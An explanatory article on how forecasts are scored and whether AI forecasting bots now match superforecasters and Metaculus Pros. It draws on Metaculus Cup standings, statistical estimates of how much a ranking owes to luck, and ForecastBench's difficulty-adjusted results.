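# AI forecasters and the best human forecasters: how close they are

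## How forecasts are scored and who the best human forecasters are

Judgmental forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future events by weighing the available evidence, usually where no reliable statistical model exists. People use it to forecast elections, wars, interest rates, epidemics and company results. Researchers began running large forecasting tournaments with exact scoring in the 2010s, and in July 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a tournament series for AI systems. The systems run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can read, reason and answer in words. Can these systems forecast as well as the best people?

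Forecasting has an advantage over most tests of AI. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Dan Gardner points out that the mass of text a model was trained on may help it on many benchmarks, whereas nobody yet knows the answer to a forecasting question. (Gardner wrote the 2015 book *Superforecasting* with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research started the tournaments.) But any judgment of whether AI forecasts as well as the best people depends on how probabilities are scored and which people are chosen for the comparison.

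### What a forecasting question looks like

In 2011 a tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. In early 2026 Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file the first registration papers for a share listing before 15 March. Each question names an event and a deadline, and it resolves once the outcome is clear under its written rules. Most questions have a yes-or-no answer. For others the answer is a number, such as Tesla's deliveries in a quarter, or one of several options, and the forecaster spreads probability across the possible answers.

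Forecasts need precise wording because vague ones are hard to check. A pundit who says that something "might happen" could mean a chance of 10% or of 90%, as *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes, and a pundit whose forecast looks wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or is merely late. Prominent experts have reason to stay vague, because high-status forecasters who commit to a number can at best keep their standing and will more often lose some of it, as Tetlock said at a panel in June 2026 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

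*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that precise tournament questions leave out the messiness of real decisions, so skill at answering them may not fully carry over to those decisions.

### From counting right answers to the Brier score

The obvious way to score forecasts, counting how often they were on the right side of 50%, treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast. It also favors anyone who always predicts that nothing will happen. Around 2011, fatal clashes involving government forces in the South or East China Sea had a base rate (past frequency) of roughly 20% in any four months. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right about four times in five without knowing anything about the region.

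The standard way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
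| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Some older studies add together the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so readers need to know which scale a study uses to interpret its results.

Squaring removes an incentive to exaggerate that simpler rules leave in place. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. Suppose a forecaster's score is just the probability placed on whatever happened, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but could raise that to 0.80 by saying 5%.

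Under the Brier score it does not. Take a forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting either 70% or 90% gives 0.17.

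The second term, q(1 − q), is the same whatever the forecaster reports. If q is the best estimate anyone could make, that term is irreducible error, and it differs from question to question. For example, it is much easier to forecast whether Scotland will declare independence within the month than who will be president of Russia in several years. Two equally skilled forecasters can therefore have very different Brier scores if they answered different sets of questions. This is a serious problem when the humans in a comparison answered their questions years before the machines did.

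### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is only part of good forecasting, though people often treat it as the whole.

If 40 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Their Brier score is 0.24. Another forecaster says 10% on half the questions, of which five resolve yes, and 70% on the other half, of which 35 do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.15. The difference of 0.09 comes entirely from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones. Many writers call this ability discrimination. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*,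 call it resolution. They give a general formula in which the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events were.

The distinction matters for AI forecasters because the two faults need different fixes. If a system's probabilities are consistently too cautious or too extreme, a developer can correct them with a simple formula, such as Platt scaling, but this won't help a system that can't distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

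### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus uses a log score, ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and multiplies it by 100. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast 99.9% instead of 99% adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score but lowers the Metaculus score by about 230 points. In 2024, one bot (an AI system that forecasts without human help on each question) gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, and lost 383 points on that question when the song won.

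A raw log score is hard to read, so Metaculus compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. The resulting peer score, in the form Metaculus gives it, is

100 × (ln p − ln GM)

where GM is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the actual outcome. A positive figure means better than the others. On any one question all the peer scores sum to zero, so a peer score always depends on the company: +15 in a field of weak bots and +15 in a field of experts are different achievements.

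Metaculus compares two forecasters or two teams using the head-to-head score, which is the peer score calculated as if they were the only participants. It equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave the actual outcome, so zero means they were equally accurate.

Suppose a bot gives an event a 70% chance and a team of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, top forecasters the platform selects and pays, gives it 80%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), a loss of about 13 points. If it doesn't, the bot gave the actual outcome 30% and the team gave it 20%, so the bot scores 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), a gain of about 41 points. The bot's average score would be zero if such events happened about 75% of the time.

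The same example shows why these contests need so many questions. Suppose the true chance is 80%, as the Pros forecast. They gain 13 points four times in five and lose 41 otherwise, for an average edge of about 2.6 points a question. Individual results vary so much that it would take some 270 independent questions for that edge to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Real questions are not fully independent. For example, Metaculus once asked, country by country, whether 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox, and a single outbreak could have made most of the answers yes. Its analysts proposed giving linked questions less weight, so that a group of three counts as one and a half questions.

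Rankings also depend on when forecasters start and how many questions they answer. In an ordinary Metaculus tournament, a forecaster's score on a question is an average over the whole time the question is open, with zero for any time before the first forecast, and the ranking adds up scores over all questions. A good forecaster who starts late or skips questions therefore ranks lower. In a bot tournament in early 2026, Metaculus ranked one bot 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions, though its average score would have put it in the top five. For most of its comparisons between bots and Pros, Metaculus therefore uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one fixed moment, and its head-to-head scores cover only the questions that both sides answered.

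### Tetlock's experts and the intelligence tournament

Modern interest in who forecasts well goes back to the 1980s. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts flatly disagreed about where the cold war was heading, and began to collect predictions he could check later. By 2005, when he published *Expert Political Judgment*, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Popular accounts reduced this to the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and his colleagues later cautioned that the study recorded how the experts normally performed, not the best they could do, because it had no prizes or public winners and he had promised them anonymity.

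From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded a test in which five university groups forecast hundreds of questions of the kind its analysts face, and were scored with the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in all four years. It recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. In the first two years, its best method of pooling forecasts beat the plain average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60% and the rival groups by 40%. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) repeats a well-known claim that the project also outdid professional analysts who had classified information. That claim comes from a separate 2015 comparison by other researchers, not from the project's own randomised trials.

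The trials are the stronger evidence. The project assigned volunteers at random to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year the project also took the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people, and put them into five teams of their own. It called them superforecasters. The second-year Brier scores, halved here to fit the 0 to 1 scale, cover questions that stayed open for at least a month:

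| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

When a question opened, the forecasts of untrained people working alone were barely more accurate than always answering 50%. The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as those people were in its last. The superforecasters also didn't fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had just been lucky.

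It is harder to say how much of this was talent. Tetlock and his colleagues assigned training at random, but they chose superforecasters for their past results, and those chosen then behaved differently. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They also had each other to argue with and a flattering title to live up to. Tetlock and his colleagues admitted that they did not know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label. The term "superforecaster" therefore reflects a great deal of effort and good teammates as well as ability, and a test that asks each superforecaster for one quick forecast does not measure all of that.

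Even the good methods failed on some questions. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which resolved the question about fatal clashes at sea. Forecasters had been lowering their probabilities of such a clash for months, and the trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

### Why averaging many forecasts helps

Pooling forecasts contributed more to the project's win than any single treatment of the forecasters. Tetlock and his colleagues credited recruitment, training and teamwork with gains of roughly 10% each, and better statistical pooling with a further 35% over a plain average.

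Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose three people give 60%, 75% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.01, which average 0.0775. The mean of their forecasts is 75%, which scores 0.0625. The difference of 0.015 is the variance of the three forecasts. In general, the Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average of the members' scores minus the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast can therefore score worse than the best member but never worse than the members' average, and its advantage over that average grows as they disagree more.

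That disagreement is largely noise, meaning random scatter in judgment. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reviewed the four years and found that averaging helped almost entirely by cancelling noise. To their surprise, noise reduction also accounted for more than half of the gain from training, from teams and from grouping the best people together. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, which matters when the "crowd" is repeated runs of one AI model.

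A plain average can also be too cautious. If ten people each say 70% for different good reasons, the combined evidence justifies a higher forecast. The project's algorithms therefore moved such averages closer to 0% or 100%, for example from 70% to perhaps 90%, which forecasters call extremizing. It helped most with large numbers of people working separately. The superforecaster teams didn't need it because their members had already shared what they knew. A crowd doesn't have to be large, either. Mellers and her co-authors cite research in which the average of the five best-qualified people predicted accurately across many subjects.

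### Four human yardsticks

"Human-level forecasting" is therefore an ambiguous phrase. The lowest standard is the public, people with no record of forecasting skill. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that the people in one comparison with LLMs were educated and reasonably numerate but not the elite. The gap between the public and superforecasters is large. The Brier Index runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better and constant 50% forecasts earn 50. Harford reports scores of 62.8 for ordinary people and 68.9 for superforecasters.

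A platform's combined forecast is harder to beat than its individual forecasters. Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, scores better than most of those users. Copying it is an easy way to get a decent score, so many tournaments hide it for a while after a question opens.

The next benchmark is the individual top forecaster. Above that is a team or median of top forecasters, which benefits from both selecting skilled people and averaging their forecasts. A bot may beat one benchmark and fall short of the next within the same few months. In early 2025, Metaculus entered its own simple bot, running OpenAI's o1 model, in its public Quarterly Cup. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus report that it came 25th of 617 participants, in the top 5%, though some of those participants had answered only a single question. On a separate set of 96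 questions that quarter, the same bot finished behind all ten individual Pros it was compared with.

Two organisations choose their "top forecasters" separately. Metaculus picks its Pros from its own users, based on their records. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, certifies superforecasters and owns the word as a trademark. Its head, Warren Hatch, stresses the difference in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Hatch says a person needs at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider certifying them, and that its real product is a team process. Hatch sells that process, so has an interest in the distinction, but the point is fair. Matching one group does not show that a bot matches the other.

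The third organisation is the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock. It runs ForecastBench, the main test of AI systems against superforecasters. Its human standard is the median of many superforecasters' answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in recent AI studies, too, "superforecaster level" usually means the pooled judgment of experts rather than one person's. Good Judgment considers even ForecastBench's median too low a bar, objecting in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. A median of such answers keeps the benefit of averaging but loses most of what discussion and constant revision added in the original trials.

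## The August 2026 essay and the Metaculus Cup

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster certified by Good Judgment, writes a newsletter about forecasting called *Telling the Future*. In an essay published there on 31 July 2025, "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", he argued that the best LLMs "still can't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions". In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published on 22 August 2026, he wrote that he had not thought AI forecasters were close to human performance the year before, but that he now thought they were.

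He still thinks the 2025 claim was probably true when he made it. Metaculus's Pros clearly beat a team of the best bots in the second quarter of 2025, which supports his view.

De Neufville's change of mind carries some weight because he is a superforecaster, and AI may make his own skill less valuable. But he also has an interest in AI forecasting doing well, because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that competes in the tournaments he cites. He discloses this in the essay but doesn't say when the work began. Much of his explanation of why AI forecasts well depends on his word, though the tournament results don't.

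### Why de Neufville changed his mind

In 2025 de Neufville suspected that LLMs were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing original insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. He dropped that objection once models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Those results are only indirect evidence about forecasting. A model working on a proof can try another idea when one fails, and anyone competent can check the final answer. A forecaster has to wait until the question resolves, and even then one outcome is little evidence of whether the reasoning was good. Success in mathematics removes a reason to think that LLMs could never forecast well, but it doesn't show that they do.

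De Neufville still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than ours, because a model hasn't lived in the world and lacks a tacit sense of how things tend to go. His main argument is that this matters less than he used to think, because people often use judgment in place of analysis that would be too difficult or take too long. A person forecasting whether a government will fall before the summer may rely on a feel for the country's politics. An AI system has time to look up comparable governments, count how many fell within a similar period, and adjust that figure for the latest news. De Neufville thinks it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates and detailed analysis.

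Speed makes this practical. De Neufville estimates that an LLM can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDF files issued by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel schedule. A human forecaster could do either, but few would spend the time on one question among fifty.

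The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The comparison between half an hour and a week is one person's impression of his own working speed. Both examples come from the company he works with, and he doesn't say how either forecast scored. They show that the agent found and read unusual sources, but not that it weighed them well. The argument also doesn't cover events with few precedents, where there is little to count and forecasters must rely on judgment. De Neufville thinks people are still better at that.

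De Neufville also thinks that the remaining flaws look fixable. AI agents can't always read web pages that people can read, particularly pages that rely on JavaScript. That is an engineering problem, and he reasonably takes it as a sign that the systems can still improve substantially. He considers other flaws more fundamental: agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. The point about probability is in some tension with his earlier remark that LLMs now understand that probabilities add to 100%. He says that human forecasters have the same faults and that the problems are "probably not insurmountable", but he offers no evidence for this part, and Metaculus's log score penalizes overconfidence heavily.

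He adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A bot that ties with the best people in a 2026 contest may therefore have tied with people who were using an LLM themselves. For him, the open question is how much human supervision the AI agents still need.

The rest of his case consists of two results. One is a July report by the Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The other is the Metaculus Cup, and he puts a picture of its standings at the top of the essay.

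### How the Cup works

The Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes, and Metaculus has announced a separate summer tournament for them (Metaculus, 2026). A Cup lasts three or four months and has a prize pool of about $5,000. Metaculus releases some 50 or 60 questions in batches over the season. In summer 2025 it asked whether Thailand would have a military coup before September, and in a more recent Cup it asked who would win the elections in Nepal.

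Most entrants in the Metaculus Cup are amateurs, and many answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, only 54 of the 1,130 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions. To finish near the top, a bot mainly has to beat those 54.

The Cup uses Metaculus's ordinary tournament scoring, which rewards answering every question as well as accuracy. A person who averages 15 points on 40 questions scores 600 and finishes behind a bot that averages 13 points on 50 questions, which scores 650. A bot that runs on a schedule can answer every question, while people may miss some because of work or holidays.

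The scoring also rewards quick updating. Suppose a question is open for 60 days, and on day 20 news moves the right probability from 50% to 90%. A bot changes its forecast that day, and a busy person does so two weeks later. Both go from 50% to 90%, so their judgment is the same, but the bot can expect to score about 9 points more because its forecast was better for 14 of the 60 days. Fifteen such questions in a season would give the bot a lead of almost 130 points.

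The points a bot gains by updating every morning reflect a real advantage for anyone who wants a current probability each day. But a bot can gain them without being any better than a person at working out what the news means.

### Where the bots have finished

Bots began to place well in 2025, when Metaculus's own simple bot came 25th early in the year. The British startup Mantic came eighth in the summer Cup, which was under way when de Neufville published his first essay, and became the first bot to reach the top ten. Participants had predicted in June that the best bot would score about 40% of the top human forecasters' average, but Mantic scored more than 80% of it. It still finished five places below the Community Prediction.

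| Cup | AI system | Place | All entrants | Forecasters who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th | about 550 | 51 |
| Summer 2025 | Metaculus's bot, running Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th | about 550 | 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Metaculus's bot, running Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd | 1,130 | 54 |
| Spring 2026 | Metaculus's bot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd | 1,130 | 54 |

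Metaculus keeps its own bots simple. They read a news summary from a search service and answer a standard prompt, so they show roughly what a general-purpose model can do with little scaffolding. Among all entrants, they placed in the top 7%, then the top 5%, then the top 3%, but the last gain came from the number of entrants doubling, as the bot's place fell from 23rd to 33rd. Among forecasters who answered most of the questions, Metaculus's bots were in the lower half every time.

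The specialist companies did much better. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, calls this a statistical dead heat, given how much luck any forecasting competition involves. "Dead heat" is too strong if it means that the two sides were equally good, because that luck makes it hard to tell whether or not the winners were better.

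The same post compares the spring results with the standings partway through the summer Cup. Two people from spring's top ten, Ben Shindel and MarcosO, were in the top ten again, as were Mantic's bot and another bot, laertes. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, had dropped to about 40th. Metaculus's forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030.

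By 20 August laertes was in first place. Five of the top ten were bots, including three of the top five:

| Place | Forecaster | Points | Points behind first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 | |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 | 40 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 | 73 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 | 104 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 | 128 |

De Neufville wrote his essay two days later, so his evidence was a provisional table. Later accounts go further. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. For the Cup, he relies on a 16 September report in *The Economist* about AI beating some of the best human forecasters. That is a weaker claim, because a bot can beat some of the best forecasters and still finish behind others, as happened in the spring. Alexander gives no final places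 or scores for the summer to support his claim, so the 20 August table remains the most detailed evidence for it.

The autumn Cup began on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet. Metaculus (2026) has added a side contest in which the Community Prediction competes against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. If the community wins, the $5,000 prize pool grows by $2,500.

### How much of a ranking is luck

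Laertes led fifth place by 128 points on 20 August. Whether that is a large lead depends on how far apart two equally good forecasters would end up by chance.

Assume that the difference between their scores on a single question typically varies by 20 points, in the sense of a standard deviation. Chance differences partly cancel out over many questions, so their total grows with the square root of the number of questions. Over 50 independent questions the standard deviation is

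20 × √50 ≈ 141 points

laertes's 128-point lead over fifth place is therefore less than one standard deviation. Two forecasters of equal skill would finish at least that far apart more than a third of the time. They would finish at least 40 points apart, the gap between laertes and Ben Shindel, nearly four times in five.

The 20 points are an assumption, but Metaculus's published results give some idea of the right size. In its spring 2026 match between ten Pros and ten bots, the margins of error imply that the difference between the two teams varied by about 18 points a question. Individual scores varied more, by about 32 points for both the best Pro and the winning bot. Two individuals who answer the same questions share some of their luck, so the difference between their scores varies less, and the Cup's averaging over time may reduce the variation further. Even so, 20 is probably not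 too high. With 30 points a question, the standard deviation over a Cup would be 212.

If laertes really were better than the fifth-place bot by the margin in the table, about 2.6 points per question, it would take around 240 questions to show it at the usual 95% level. That is nearly five Cups' worth of questions, and it would take more if some of the questions are linked.

The comparison so far treats laertes and manticAI as a pair picked in advance, but they were the first and fifth of a large field. If 50 regular forecasters had exactly the same skill and their totals differed only by luck of the size assumed above, the winner would finish on average about 225 points above the middle of the field. The next four would trail the winner by about 40, 60, 80 and 90 points. The actual gaps on 20 August were 40, 73, 104 and 128. These somewhat wider gaps fit the fact that real forecasters differ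 in skill, but the top five standings would look much the same if they didn't.

Even twice as many questions as a Cup has are too few to rank forecasters reliably. In Metaculus's spring tournament for bots, Mantic's bot ranked fourth on all 297 questions. On the 99 of those questions that the Pros also answered, it ranked ninth among the bots.

The number of bots that enter also matters. If half the serious entrants in a Cup are bots, and they are exactly as good as the people, they should take about five of the top ten places, but five would be remarkable if only a handful of bots entered. De Neufville doesn't say how many did. A company can also enter more than one bot, which gives it more chances to place high by luck. Preseen had at least two in Metaculus's spring tournament for bots.

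Repeated success is better evidence of skill than any single rank. Mantic's bot came eighth in summer 2025, finished in the top ten in spring 2026 and was fifth in the summer 2026 Cup on 20 August. In a field of 50 equally skilled forecasters, each would have a one in 125 chance of being in the top ten of three given Cups. That figure overstates the evidence for skill, because the bot was chosen after the fact and only Cups in which it did well were counted. Comparing the spring and summer 2026 standings avoids some of this bias. If the same 50 equally skilled forecasters had entered both Cups, about two of the spring's top ten would have been in the summer's top ten by luck. Four were, two people and two bots. This is weak evidence of lasting skill among both people and bots, and it is consistent with the view that the best bots are now among the Cup's strongest regular entrants.

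The Metaculus Cup results do not show that AI forecasters equal the best human forecasters. Pros and superforecasters may enter the Cup, but they don't have to enter or keep their forecasts up to date, and they would be competing for a share of only $5,000. De Neufville himself warns that the recent tournaments are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Metaculus's matches between Pros and bots are stricter, and they use spot scores, which don't reward quick updating. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won the summer 2026 match by 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck.

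## ForecastBench: AI systems against superforecasters

De Neufville's other evidence comes from ForecastBench, the benchmark on which FRI reported parity in July 2026. It avoids the main problems of the Metaculus Cup. Entrants forecast by a fixed date and can't revise afterwards, so frequent updating gives no advantage, and the humans are superforecasters rather than whoever chooses to enter. But the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the AI systems that now rank beside them answered different questions up to two years later, so FRI has to estimate how the two groups would have compared on the same questions.

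### How a round works

A program updates ForecastBench's bank of questions every night, and every two weeks it draws a round of 500. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which the program writes by filling in templates with figures from ACLED (a database of conflicts and protests), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia.

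*How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gives example questions from September 2025. One market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the past year. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later.

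All forecasts are due before the outcomes exist. Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, for deadlines that range from a week to ten years. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *ForecastBench* that AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before forecasts are due, which makes it impractical for people to answer them all by hand.

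Forecasters get a starting point. For a dataset question, they see a recent value of the series. For a market question, they usually see the shown price, which is the market's probability ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw it too, and some models have simply copied it.

FRI publishes three rankings. New entries first appear on the preliminary board once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after they forecast. This board excludes market questions. After 50 days an entry can join the tournament board, which gives market and dataset questions equal weight and allows any tools or scaffold. FRI chose 50 days because earlier rankings were too unstable. The baseline board covers models that work without search, scaffolds or the market price, and FRI plans to retire it.

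### The 39 superforecasters

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days to answer 20 questions each, drawn at random from a set of 200. About 110 of the 200 were dataset questions with eight deadlines each, so a typical superforecaster had to give nearly 100 probabilities. They worked alone for roughly the first half of the period, and then could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question and answer extra ones. Every question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average. The median counted as the superforecasters' answer.

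The researchers also paid for a comparison with the public. They recruited 500 people online, who answered 20 questions each in a one-hour survey. The Brier scores below cover deadlines of up to 180 days:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best LLM | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

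People and models answered the same 200 questions, and the superforecasters clearly did best. If the best model had been just as good, a gap this large would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly tied with the public overall, doing better on dataset questions and worse on market questions. Some market questions were still open, so the researchers scored forecasts on those against the platform's latest crowd forecast.

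Models in that first round also answered 500 questions that paired two events and asked for the probability of each combination of outcomes. They did especially badly on these. With the pairs included, the best model scored 0.130, against an estimated 0.076 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters hadn't answered the paired questions, so the researchers estimated their answers by multiplying their forecasts for the single events. Current rounds have 500 questions, none of them paired.

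### Adjusting for difficulty

The 2024 result needed no correction because everyone answered the same questions. In later comparisons, forecasters answered different questions, so FRI estimates how difficult each question was and adjusts the scores.

For a market question, FRI takes the market's own error as the difficulty. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's Brier score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from ForecastBench's public data and code. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On those, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. FRI then adds the average difficulty of all the market questions in its pool, which was 0.0769 that month:

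0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and random error. Suppose an older LLM scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.19 on the 2025 questions. The 2025 questions then look harder by 0.04. If superforecasters scored 0.12 on the 2024 questions and a new system scored 0.15 on the 2025 questions, the new system's adjusted score is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, which ranks it above the superforecasters.

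The real calculation includes hundreds of forecasters at once and often connects them through several generations of models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two can be compared only through intermediate models. FRI also stops using a model to estimate question difficulty more than a year after its training data ends, so connecting new models to the 2024 results requires more intermediate models as time passes.

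FRI tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by ordinary Brier scores. The adjustment assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score, which is not quite right. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so the adjustment makes forecasters who answered harder questions look better than they are. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their figure only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, in their favor. That check covers only the market half of the benchmark.

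Since March 2026, FRI has published the results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

The superforecasters' score of 0.0596 becomes 75.6 on the index, which doesn't mean they got 75.6% of questions right. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the example of someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't. That person is on the right side every time but scores only 51, one point more than someone who always answers 50%. They also corrected their earlier claim that the index is a proper score. It rewards exaggeration on a single question, though this incentive almost disappears over hundreds of questions.

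A forecaster's index can also change even when their forecasts haven't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their lead over the market price was 0.0173 both times. The index fell because newer questions had raised the average difficulty that FRI adds back. Index figures from different dates therefore can't be compared, and neither can percentage gaps in error. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's error on market questions at about 50% more than the superforecasters'. The same gap would have been about 33% with August's average difficulty.

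### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

In October 2025, the superforecasters still led clearly, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that from always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast, second only to the superforecasters a year before, had dropped to 22nd.

GPT-4.5's score is a poor guide to what AI could do at the time. It overstated the model's forecasting ability on market questions, where GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price it was given. But FRI ran its models with simple prompts and no access to news, so a system that could search for information would probably have done better.

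FRI tested that by opening the tournament board to outside entries the same month. By January 2026, a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI were tied for second place, ahead of all the models FRI had run itself. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the remaining gap at 0.017, about as much as the best LLMs had improved in a year.

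| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score, overall (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Adjusted Brier score, overall (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 75.6 | 76.6 |

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators said AI had caught up. By 13 April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen back below the superforecasters. Good Judgment attributed the early lead to noise in a small sample and pointed out that the leaderboard covered only dataset questions, on which it expects AI to do well.

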